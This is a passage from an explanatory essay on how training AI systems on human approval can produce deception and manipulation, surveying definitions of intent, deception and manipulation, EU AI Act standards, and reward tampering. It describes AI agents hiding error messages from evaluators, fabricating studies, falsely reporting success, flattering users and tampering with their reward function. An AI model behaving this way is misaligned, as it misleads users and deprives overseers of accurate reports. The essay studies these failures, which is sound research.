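Lang and colleagues propose to remedy this with a training method that accounts for the evaluator's limited view. If developers know what an evaluator believed on seeing a silent log, they can treat the approval as a judgment of what the evaluator thought happened instead of what did happen. In the robot hand example, the approval would count in favour of actually grasping the ball.

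This doesn't always recover what the evaluator wants. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely, adding 100 points to one and subtracting 100 from the other doesn't change any of the evaluator's choices. A learning method that happened to add the points to the version with hidden errors would train the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity and give an exact formula for it. It is zero in the NumPy example.

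They tested the remedy on four versions of the two tasks, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three cases. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. They attributed one of the three successes to luck because some ambiguity remained in that case too. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about what the evaluator wants. But a developer would still have to know those beliefs, which differ from person to person, and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a computer's state.

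Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole runs with beliefs about a few features that people care about, such as whether a program works. This also covers evaluators who see everything but can't judge it, such as a reader who can't follow a proof. They show that developers don't need to know the evaluator's exact beliefs if they have a broader model that can represent those beliefs and the feedback leaves no ambiguity in that model. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, but they haven't tested this.

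Evaluators could also ask the agent what it did. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of training a system to report honestly what it believes, including about things people cannot observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) found that feedback on answers is not enough to guarantee honest reports. If evaluators make mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, a system that answers optimally in every situation will report what the evaluators believe instead of what it believes. No real system is optimal in every situation, so real systems may not behave this way.

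Their second result concerns evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Training may then produce an honest system or one that predicts the evaluator, because both earn the same reward. For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of programs as working or faulty. A system that learns to recognise faults would give the same answers on all of these programs as one that learns to predict the engineer's verdict. The two would differ only on programs whose faults the engineer would miss.

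## Definitions of manipulation that require intent

An AI agent that hides error messages because training favoured doing so leaves people with false beliefs. By many definitions, however, it deceives or manipulates them only if it acts in order to have that effect. Without this condition, it is hard to distinguish a liar from someone who passes on an honest mistake.

### Deception and manipulation between people

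Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, gives an example that this definition excludes. Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so on Monday she thinks it is Tuesday. She shows the phone to John, who believes it too. Mary has misled John, but she hasn't deceived him, because she believed it herself.

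*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a slightly broader version of the traditional definition of deception, taken from the philosopher Thomas Carson, in which the deceiver only has to not believe that the statement is true. A language model that makes up a study without any view on whether the study exists could therefore deceive under Carson's version but not under the traditional one.

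Manipulation covers more than causing false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He might exaggerate the advantages of the option he prefers, make her feel guilty, nag her or make her doubt her own judgment. People would call most of these tactics manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common.

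*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it, so the definition excludes nagging and peer pressure, which are easy to notice. A chatbot's flattery fits this description of covert influence rather well, because users see the compliment but not the ratings that made compliments common. But "targeting" a weakness seems to require someone to choose it.

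The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that people manipulate when they try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Noggle takes these ideals to be the manipulator's own, so the manipulator must be trying to induce a state that he himself considers faulty. Others hold that the state must be faulty in fact. Both views require someone to try to induce the faulty state, and on Noggle's view a system with no ideals of its own could never manipulate anyone.

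Marcia Baron, also a philosopher, proposes a weaker requirement, on which it is enough to aim at getting other people to do what one wants while being reckless about how one does it. A manipulator therefore doesn't have to want anyone to end up with a false belief or a misplaced emotion, and may not even be aware of having the aim. Kate Manne supports a similar view with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who show her too little attention. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them, although she has no conscious intention of doing so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone who thinks manipulation requires conscious intent can deny that Joan manipulates. That denial is less plausible for young children, who often seem manipulative before they can form complicated intentions.

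### Formal definitions of intent

Philosophers can usually assume that a person has aims. For AI systems, researchers have tried to define intent in terms they could in principle check.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with an agent that has probabilities for what its actions will cause and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. The agent intended an action a if it performed a, could have done something else, and expected none of the alternatives to be better:

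expected utility of a ≥ expected utility of a′, for every alternative a′

An agent intends an outcome if that outcome was a reason for acting. The test is to suppose that the outcome will happen anyway and ask whether some other action would then be at least as good. If so, the agent intended the outcome. In one example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Sibella is having lunch with Rufus. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends Rufus's death. He would still plant it if it couldn't affect Sibella, so he doesn't intend hers.

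Suppose the hypothetical model whose made-up evidence raises approval of its wrong answers from 40% to 70% values only approval. It fabricates evidence in order to win approval, because a plain answer would do just as well if evaluators were going to approve 70% of its wrong answers anyway. If evaluators approve because they believe the answer, the model also intends the false belief as a means of winning approval.

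Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on criminal law, mostly British. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It is able to observe or infer the result.
3. It foresees, by its own estimate, that its action can cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or it had alternatives that it considered less likely to cause it.

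An intended result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away, expecting to miss, still intends to kill. People also intend the means they choose to reach a goal. An English court found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had nevertheless intended to corrupt a public official.

Criminal law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects that a person foresees as practically certain. The standard example is someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance but does not want to kill the passengers. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the deaths are unintended, since the bomber would have acted the same way without them. Ashton counts them as intended, even if the bomb is unreliable, because the passengers will almost certainly die if the plan succeeds. Similarly, a system that aimed only at a thumbs-up but foresaw that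 its answer would almost certainly leave the user with a false belief would obliquely intend that belief.

Recklessness and negligence are less serious than intent. A reckless person knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed.

All of this assumes that the system makes some estimate of what its actions will cause. Ashton doubts that a system intends the results of actions it tries at random early in training, because it tries them to find out what they do. The case is less clear for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns which actions lead to reward without building an explicit model of the world. RLHF usually uses this kind of learning. Ashton thinks such systems plan implicitly, because the rewards they expect carry information about which later situations are desirable.

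Ward and colleagues define deception entirely through behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement to be true and would have acted differently had it known the statement to be false. It intends an effect if it would have chosen differently had the effect already been achieved. Agent S then deceives agent T about a statement if

1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
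2. T believes the statement, which is false, and
3. S does not believe it.

They illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong with 90% probability, and only the defender knows whether it is. It gains 2 points if the attacker stays away and 1 point for holding its position when strong or retreating when weak. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. If the attacker attacks whenever the defender retreats and otherwise stays away, a weak defender gets 2 points for holding its position and only 1 for retreating, so the defender always holds. When it is weak, it deceives the attacker. It holds its position to prevent the attack, and the attacker wrongly acts as though the defender were strong. The defender doesn't believe this itself, because it would hold its position whether it was strong or weak.

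The definition excludes a submarine that honestly reports the location of a minefield but is misheard because of noise. It also excludes a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time and makes an honest mistake.

### Four axes of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a single definition of manipulation by AI systems. They describe four axes along which possible definitions differ:

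- **Incentives.** To find out whether training rewards a system for influencing people, one can draw a diagram of what causes what and look for a path that leads from the system's output, through a person's beliefs or preferences, to the reward.
- **Intent.** The question is whether the system behaves "as if it is reasoning and pursuing an incentive", which it could do without having a mind.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. If people know about the influence and agree to it, they consider it persuasion, and if people know but don't agree, coercion.
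- **Harm.** One would have to compare how people fare with how they would have fared without the influence. This is difficult because people also change on their own, and much influence is welcome, such as a recommendation that keeps someone informed.

Researchers can study a system's incentives by examining how developers train it, and covertness and harm by examining its effects on people. Intent is the only one of the four axes that depends on how the system arrives at its behaviour.

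### The case for requiring intent

One reason to require intent is to exclude accidents. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that covertly harms someone while trying out actions at random. The training reward may well favour the harmful action, but the system doesn't perform it consistently, so calling this manipulation seems too broad. However, they contrast incidental behaviour with a deliberate, systematic pattern, and a habit instilled by training fits neither description because it is systematic but not deliberate. Researchers could rule out an accident by counting how often the behaviour occurs, without establishing whether anything in the system plans it.

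Knowing a system's intent would also help predict what it will do in new situations. Suppose a chatbot cites studies that don't exist, and a user says they don't trust citations. If the chatbot only has a habit of adding citations, it will probably keep adding them. If it is trying to make the user believe its answer, it will switch to whatever this user finds convincing.

Thormann uses a similar distinction to argue that purely behavioural definitions of AI deception are inadequate. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, for example, defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people further from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Thormann objects that this also covers honest mistakes. A language model might have learned from internet forums the false claim that there is an official seahorse emoji, and might convince a user of it by linking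 to one of the forums. Thormann sees this as the same kind of error as Mary's.

Thormann's alternative avoids human beliefs and desires, which many philosophers hesitate to attribute to AI systems. It uses "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", internal states that together produce behaviour which tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. The system must also be able to combine these states flexibly, so that a change in either one leads to different behaviour. Even a thermostat qualifies, because it has a measured temperature and a target and responds to changes in both. It cannot deceive, however, because strategic deception requires a system to

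- cause someone to have a false g-belief,
- g-believe that the content is false, and
- act because it g-desires that the other has this g-belief and g-believes that the action will produce it.

On this view, a language model may be sycophantic simply because contradicting users led to poor ratings. Thormann compares this to an opossum playing dead when a predator appears, a reflex that doesn't show any wish to fool the predator. Thormann considers strategic deception a better guide to serious risks than misleading statements in general, because a system that can adapt to what each person knows and is inclined to believe is more likely to deceive them.

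Thormann's argument best supports distinguishing the two kinds of system. It doesn't show that the reflexive kind is harmless, since a reflex that millions of users encounter can do a great deal of damage. The seahorse example is a problem mainly for definitions that look at a single statement. If training had made false claims with links more common because raters accepted them, the example would resemble Mary's mistake less closely.

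Intent also matters for blame. Every answer influences its reader somehow, but some ways of influencing people are still worse than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this kind of point with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out of the door has no excuse. Courts also consider intent. In a 2020 case in Singapore, a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, using a fallback price that its programmer had set months earlier. The judges reasoned that such a program always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so they considered what the programmer had known when he wrote it. They let the trades stand because nobody could show that he had designed it to profit from other people's mistakes.

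### The case against requiring intent

Intent is hard to measure. Ward and colleagues concede that an observer may be unable to infer an agent's beliefs and intentions from its behaviour. Inspecting the system's internals could help, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a system may represent the world in concepts unlike ours, so we might not recognise a plan to influence someone. There is some evidence on the separate question of whether today's language models represent what their users believe.

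Under the formal definitions, whether someone intended an outcome can also depend on how the situation is modeled. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intent depends on the choice of model.

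When a definition of intent is applied to a language model, the choice of utility function matters most, because nobody has written one down for the model. The training score is an obvious candidate, but using it means that any behaviour that scores at least as well as the alternatives counts as intended, so intent adds almost nothing to incentive. The conclusion that the invented model intended to deceive its evaluators tacitly assumed that the training score was its utility function.

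Many researchers also dispute that language models have intentions. Some philosophers attribute beliefs and desires to the models because doing so explains and predicts what they do. Others object that the models' behaviour is too unstable for this, or that the models repeat patterns from their training data or only play a character who has intentions. A definition that requires intent can't be applied to a language model until this dispute is resolved, at least for that model.

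Finally, a requirement of intent can leave harm without a remedy. Traders commit an offence called spoofing when they place orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. An algorithm could learn to place and cancel the same orders without any provable intent. American law on market manipulation requires intent, but British regulators can act without it. Some philosophers also think that manipulation in general does not require intent. Michael Klenk, for example, thinks it is enough not to care whether one's influence gives people good reasons.

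### What the accounts imply for a trained habit

A hypothetical chatbot praises every business plan, whoever is asking, because users rated praise highly during training. Nothing inside it tracks what the user believes. A user with a bad plan comes away thinking the plan is good.

| Account | Does the chatbot manipulate or deceive the user? |
|---|---|
| Traditional definition of deception | No, because it has no intent and doesn't believe that the plan is bad |
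| Susser and colleagues | No, although the influence is covert and exploits a weakness |
| Noggle | No, because nobody is trying to give the user a faulty belief |
| Baron | No, because it has no aim, but its developer might |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | It intends the effect only if one takes the training score as its utility |
| Ashton | It has no direct or oblique intent unless it forecasts the effect, at least implicitly |
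| Carroll and colleagues | It has the incentive, and its influence is probably covert and harmful, but it has no intent |
| Thormann | No, because the praise is a conditioned response |

The answer would change if training had instead produced a chatbot that tracks what each user believes and chooses its words accordingly. Thormann allows for this, since being useful in training can be what makes a state a g-belief or g-desire. So the fact that training rewarded a behaviour doesn't show whether the system produces it reflexively or strategically.

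Ward and colleagues' definition is missing from the table because it gives two answers, depending on whether it is applied to a single response or to training. The user wrongly believes that the plan is good, and the chatbot doesn't believe it, since it praises every plan equally. The remaining condition is that the chatbot intends to win the user's thumbs-up, and the test is what it would have done if the thumbs-up had been certain anyway. At the moment of answering, it would still have praised the plan, so it has no intent. But if raters had approved of every answer during training, the chatbot wouldn't have learned to praise everything, so the effect on raters does explain the behaviour. In the war game the two questions are the same because the defender chooses its own policy, whereas a chatbot's policy comes from a training process, which has no intentions.

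Baron's condition could apply to the developer, who wants people to keep using the chatbot. A developer who knows that flattery earns higher ratings, and trains on those ratings without checking for flattery, is reckless about the means to that aim. On Baron's account, that developer may be manipulating users even though the chatbot has no aims of its own. A developer who had never considered the risk would at most be negligent, which isn't enough to meet Baron's condition.

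## Definitions of manipulation that do not require intent

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues against definitions on which a manipulator must intend to trick people. Klenk's example is software that some companies use to show website visitors several versions of a page and automatically keep the one that sells most. That version may make a subscription very tedious to cancel, although nobody at the company asked for that. Klenk counts this as manipulation because the company wanted sales and did not care how it got them. Training on approval is similar, because it tries many outputs and reinforces those that people rate highly.

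### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

On what Klenk calls the indifference view, manipulation is influence that aims at a particular goal by means that were not chosen to reveal reasons to the person influenced. An influence reveals reasons if it helps people see why they should believe or do something, and respond for that reason. Arguments can do this, but so can pictures and displays of emotion.

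Requiring a goal excludes accidents, but the goal need not be anyone's intention. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, gives the example of YouTube's "watch next" list, whose function is to keep people watching. The system picks an extremist video if it is likely to hold the viewer's attention, regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch it.

On this view, the influence doesn't have to be hidden either, whereas Susser and colleagues hold that it does. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. The father's guilt-tripping is obvious, but it still seems manipulative.

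Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* turns the idea into two conditions. An influencer who violates either one manipulates:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
2. Whatever method the influencer had chosen, it would have revealed reasons.

The second condition covers a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because these voters respond to good arguments. Klenk considers the politician manipulative even though the voters learn real reasons, because the politician chose the arguments only as the most effective tool available.

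Training on approval fits this description closely. In the invented example, evaluators accept more wrong answers when those answers cite a made-up study, so training favours made-up studies. This violates the first condition, because a made-up study gives the reader no real reason to believe the answer. If the evaluators checked every study, training would drop the made-up ones and satisfy the first condition. It would still violate the second, because the same training with less careful evaluators would have produced a different result.

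RLHF had already trained ChatGPT for human approval as well as text prediction by 2024, when Klenk described tuning a chatbot for effective influence as a possible future use, on the grounds that systems such as ChatGPT only predicted text. In 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward, which brought ChatGPT's training closer to the tuning Klenk described.

This definition may be too broad. If a chatbot that answers accurately because accuracy wins approval is manipulative in the same way as the politician, then almost every generative AI system is manipulative, and the word no longer separates good systems from bad ones. Klenk recognises this risk and says such a result would not be at all helpful.

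To avoid this problem, Klenk suggests comparing what a system produces with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A large difference would indicate indifference. In the invented example, a model with that aim would output "I don't know", whereas the trained model cites a study that doesn't exist. An accurate chatbot would show little difference, so the comparison would clear it of manipulation. But it would also clear the politician, whose arguments were good. A defender of the view has to give up either the verdict on the politician or the hope of clearing most chatbots.

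Klenk could also accept that the definition covers many systems but deny that all of them are objectionable. On this view, an influence either is or isn't manipulation, but how wrong it is depends on the context. For instance, parents often get small children to do things without explaining the reasons, and few people mind. This makes the definition easier to accept, but a developer would then need another standard to decide which systems to change.

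Klenk doubts that developers can reliably prevent manipulation by asking raters to mark manipulative outputs and training against them, because people are poor at noticing manipulation and their idea of it often differs from the philosophers'. A system trained this way would learn to avoid only the kinds of manipulation that raters recognise.

### What a person would conclude with more information and time

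Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, leaves aside how an influence came about. If a system can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician, it is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. Tarsney therefore defines deception and manipulation by their effects on the person:

- A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the person's beliefs further from those they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
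- A statement is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move the person's behaviour further from what they would endorse under those conditions.

A person is in semi-ideal conditions once they have seen all the public information relevant to a question and had enough time to think about it. They may still reason badly or reach a false conclusion. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could approximate them and observe what people conclude.

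Tarsney illustrates deception with a person who gives a claim the probability p and would give it a higher probability, q, under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that leaves the person at a new probability b is deceptive if

|b − q| > q − p

This happens if b falls below p or rises above 2q − p. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplement will help them sleep, and would settle on 70% after reading all the research. An answer that tends to lower their estimate or raise it above 90% is deceptive. An answer that raises it to 85% exaggerates the evidence, but it isn't deceptive, because the user ends up closer to 70% than they started. If the user had started at 30%, no exaggeration could count as deceptive, since even complete certainty is closer to 70% than 30% is.

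Whether an answer counts as deceptive also depends on how one measures distance. Tarsney mentions the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, which penalizes overconfidence more. For the user who starts at 50%, it lowers the upper limit from 90% to about 86%, so an answer that leaves them at 88% is deceptive by this measure but not by the other.

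Choices have no such scale, so Tarsney only ranks them. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make someone choose an option that they would consider worse, if they were better informed, than the one they would otherwise have chosen. A chatbot that praises a weak business plan manipulates a user in this sense if the praise tends to make them quit a job they would rather have kept after reading and reflection.

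The gap between approval and true quality is close to what Tarsney calls misleading, except that Tarsney compares a person with their own better-informed self instead of with experts.

Judging deception by what a particular person would believe after seeing all the evidence has a drawback. Someone who reasons badly might still hold a false belief, and an accurate statement that talked them out of it would then count as deceptive. Tarsney prefers this personal standard because the alternative would allow AI systems to mislead people for their own good, for example by hiding the side effects of vaccines to strengthen people's justified trust in vaccines.

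Thormann's objection, that the definition also covers honest mistakes such as the claim about the seahorse emoji, is harder to answer. Tarsney argues that this is acceptable because AI systems need stricter standards than people do. People tolerate mild deception from one another, partly because they are roughly equal in their ability to persuade and to see through persuasion. An AI system can write personal messages to millions of people at once, and may become much better at persuading than they are at resisting. Tarsney also concedes that intent could help predict risk. The definition is therefore reasonable for deciding which outputs need correcting, but it doesn't reliably predict which systems will adapt when someone corrects them.

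To apply the definition directly, researchers would have to record many people's beliefs on many questions before and after they read a system's statements, and again after long study. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model. He proposes separate AI systems that check statements and add missing context, and suggests rewarding them when they move people towards the conclusions of sustained inquiry. This reward differs from ordinary approval, which people give before anyone has done that inquiry.

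### Behaviour that exists because of its influence

A definition based only on effects can count accidents as manipulation. Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of an ideal, typically in a way that isn't in the person's interest. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson test this definition with the example of Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, becomes anxious and walks awkwardly around it. The mud has given her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it would be odd to say that it manipulated her.

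"Manipulative machines", a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), proposes an additional condition. A behaviour or feature that influences someone is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence that person, or others relevantly like them, in that way.

The mud fails this condition, because its effect on passers-by has nothing to do with why it looks like a crack. Facebook's advertising algorithm meets it, because it selects advertisements by how likely the user is to respond. A chatbot's habit of praising people meets it too, if praise became common in training because it pleased raters. The words "relevantly like them" matter because the people who rated answers in training are often not the people who later read the chatbot's answers. Even if it was annotators who liked confident answers, the condition also covers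 the users whom those answers mislead.

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball also meets the condition, because its position in front of the camera became common by misleading the evaluator. It doesn't clearly meet Barnhill's definition, because a contractor loses nothing by misjudging a video clip. With both requirements, one can treat the hand as a harmless case without asking whether there was any intent to deceive.

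Some people manipulate others without knowing it, as Manne's Joan seems to do with her extravagant presents. Pepp and colleagues think Joan meets their condition because the presents' tendency to cause guilt helps explain why she gives them. Manne also discusses Neal, a character in a David Foster Wallace story who tries hard not to manipulate people but keeps doing it, apparently because he needs others to see him in a certain way.

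Manne's cases support the claim that manipulators can be unaware of what they are doing, but not the stronger claim that manipulation needs no motive. She thinks Joan's presents would probably not be manipulative if Joan had no manipulative aim, even an unconscious one. A trained chatbot may be less like Joan than it seems, because her own psychology explains her behaviour, while the chatbot's habit may be explained only by its training.

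Baron objects to a similar extension of the word "manipulation". When another philosopher, Allen Wood, argued that the institution of advertising manipulates people, Baron replied that it is better to say advertisers do. By the same reasoning, the developer manipulates users and the chatbot is only the means. Pepp and colleagues think this reasoning works better for advertising than for a system such as capitalism, where it is hard to find responsible individuals or groups. Training on approval falls in between, since the developer is easy to identify but may not have known what the training would favour.

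Pepp and colleagues also offer two ways of calling machines manipulative that don't depend on settling what the word currently means. People say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary without thinking that the scene has a mind, and they could call machines manipulative in the same loose way. They could also adopt whichever concept of manipulation best serves their purposes, which is the option Pepp and colleagues prefer. If one purpose is to find and prevent recurring harmful influence, a concept that doesn't require intent is more useful, because regulators wouldn't have to prove what any person or machine was thinking.

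In his chapter of the same collection, Klenk distinguishes manipulating from being manipulated. On his account, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, as when Othello acts on Iago's lies. Technology can enable injustices whether or not it has intentions, so a user could be manipulated even if nothing in the system manipulates them.

### Deception without a mind in animals and machines

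Biologists have a similar problem with animals, whose intentions are hard to establish. In 2005 Searcy and Nowicki proposed a definition of deception for animal communication that doesn't mention intentions. Kenton and colleagues adapted it to AI systems that use language in 2021. In their version, which Tarsney quotes, deception occurs when

1. a receiver registers a signal Y from a signaller, or the absence of a signal,
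2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and
3. X is not the case.

A harmless hoverfly that looks like a wasp meets all three requirements. A bird sees the stripes and leaves the fly alone, which benefits the fly and would be sensible if the fly could sting. The agent that hides error messages also meets them. The evaluator sees a log without errors and approves, which would be appropriate if nothing had gone wrong. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also defines deception by function, as a signal that leads the receiver to a false belief and an action that benefits the system, whether or not the system has intentions.

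What benefits a language model is harder to define than what benefits a hoverfly, which is survival and reproduction. Kenton and colleagues suggest that benefit could mean success at the training objective, or at whatever goals the system appears to pursue in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney finds the first definition too narrow and thinks the second brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences to AI systems. The first seems adequate for behaviour that arises from training on approval, since the benefit there is a higher score. It works less well for a system whose goals have drifted away from its training objective.

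Kenton and colleagues define manipulation more broadly. The person's response must benefit the system and result from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state, or pressure. They admit that this definition may be too broad. Tarsney points out that people often do well to act on trustworthy advice without deliberating, so bypassing deliberation isn't always a fault.

### Legal standards

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, concludes from the latter phrase that intention is not required. The Future of Privacy Forum reaches the same conclusion in *Red Lines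 under the EU AI Act*. However, because of the word "purposefully", a company could still argue that it never meant its system to use a manipulative or deceptive technique.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Under the guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques should take appropriate measures before release, such as safe design, technical safeguards and user controls. More generally, providers should take feasible measures to prevent harmful behaviour they can reasonably foresee. This shifts the focus from what a developer intended to what it could have foreseen. After the GPT-4o update of 2025, a developer that trains on users' ratings would find it hard to argue that flattery was unforeseeable.

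The European Commission's guidelines call for a narrow reading of the prohibitions because the fines are high, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger. Ordinary flattery will rarely cause significant harm. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding.

Consumer law also applies alongside the AI Act and has a lower threshold. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities can act without proving that the trader was negligent or meant to mislead. This test is close to Tarsney's approach, except that it refers to an average consumer instead of the person's own informed judgment. It also covers only commercial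 decisions, so it would apply to a shopping assistant that invents a product test, but probably not to a chatbot that flatters someone's poetry.

### Five cases

The table applies two accounts of manipulation that require intent, those of Susser and colleagues and of Thormann. The last three columns apply accounts that don't, which are Klenk's indifference view, Tarsney's comparison with informed judgment, and functional deception with the training score as the benefit. In the first four cases, the behaviour is a habit that training has reinforced, and nothing in the system tracks what people believe. In the last case, a model misleads someone once, by chance.

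| Case | Susser: covert exploitation | Thormann: strategic deception | Klenk: indifference | Tarsney: informed judgment | Functional deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence in a wrong answer | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False report of success | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flattery | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it distorts the user's beliefs or choices | Yes, if the praise is undeserved |
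| Video feed that maximises viewing time | Only if the company set out to exploit a weakness | No | Yes | Yes, if viewers would on reflection rather have stopped | No, unless a title or picture misleads |
| Single random misleading output | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the reader accepts it |

Tarsney wrote the definition for statements, so applying it to the video feed extends it a little. Pepp and colleagues' condition, combined with Barnhill's definition, gives nearly the same answers as the indifference view. They differ mainly on the video feed, where the combined definition's answer depends on whether the feed leaves viewers with beliefs, desires or emotions that are bad for them.

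Much of the disagreement over the first three cases is about what "manipulative" means. Someone who refuses to call the flattering chatbot manipulative can still agree that ratings made flattery common, that users come away with false beliefs, and that the developer should change the reward. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people who use "deceptive" and "manipulative" in different senses may not notice that they are arguing about different things. Barnhill recommends asking what worries people when they call an influence manipulative, and whether that worry is justified.

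An answer can harm a reader equally whether the model produced it at random or out of habit, so Tarsney's definition is useful for deciding which answers to correct. But correcting a single answer doesn't remove a habit that the reward favours, since further training is likely to bring it back. Klenk's definition and Pepp and colleagues' condition direct attention to the reward, which the developer would have to change to remove the habit.

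Accounts of manipulation also differ on whether disclosure is enough to end it. If manipulation has to be hidden, a company could end it by telling users that it trained its chatbot on their ratings. Klenk rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden, and he worries that it shifts the burden from the manipulator to the victim, who must learn to spot the influence. The daughter who cancelled her trip could see what her father was doing. If flattery works the same way, disclosure would leave most of the problem in place.

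The most consequential disagreement is about a system that currently gives good answers only because its evaluators are careful. On Tarsney's view, nothing is wrong with the system as long as people end up with beliefs they would endorse after study. On Klenk's view, it is already faulty, because nothing in its training would stop it from giving misleading answers where evaluators can't tell good answers from bad ones. A developer following either view would test the system's effects on people, and might find no problem. Klenk's view would also lead the developer to examine the questions that evaluators can't check, where the same reward could favour misleading answers and effects would be hardest to test.

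## Exploiting an evaluator's errors and changing the evaluator

An answer that cites a made-up study wins approval because of a mistake the evaluator was already prone to make. Outputs can also change the evaluator so that later outputs win approval, as when months of praise leave a user impatient with criticism. The two failures need different remedies, because showing people a missing fact can correct a mistake but may not reverse a change in what they want.

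### Fixed and changeable evaluators

The simplest model of an evaluator is a function r(x) that gives each output x a fixed score, whatever the evaluator saw before. If q(x) is the output's true quality on the same scale, the evaluator overrates the output when r(x) is greater than q(x). A system exploits the evaluator's errors by producing outputs the evaluator overrates.

A person's verdict also depends on their state, s, which includes their beliefs, mood, preferences and standards. Outputs alter that state, so the model needs two rules:

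score at turn t = r(x_t, s_t)

state at turn t + 1 = f(x_t, s_t)

An output changes the evaluator if it causes the evaluator to score later outputs differently. If those scores are higher, training that counts them rewards the change.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) drew a similar distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They use "reward tampering" for a system's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, and exclude gaming, in which the system scores well under a reward function it leaves unchanged. One form is feedback tampering, in which the system influences the feedback that trains or updates the reward function. In their example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function wrongly rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent visits them, and the agent can also change the function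 itself by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximises its reward changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

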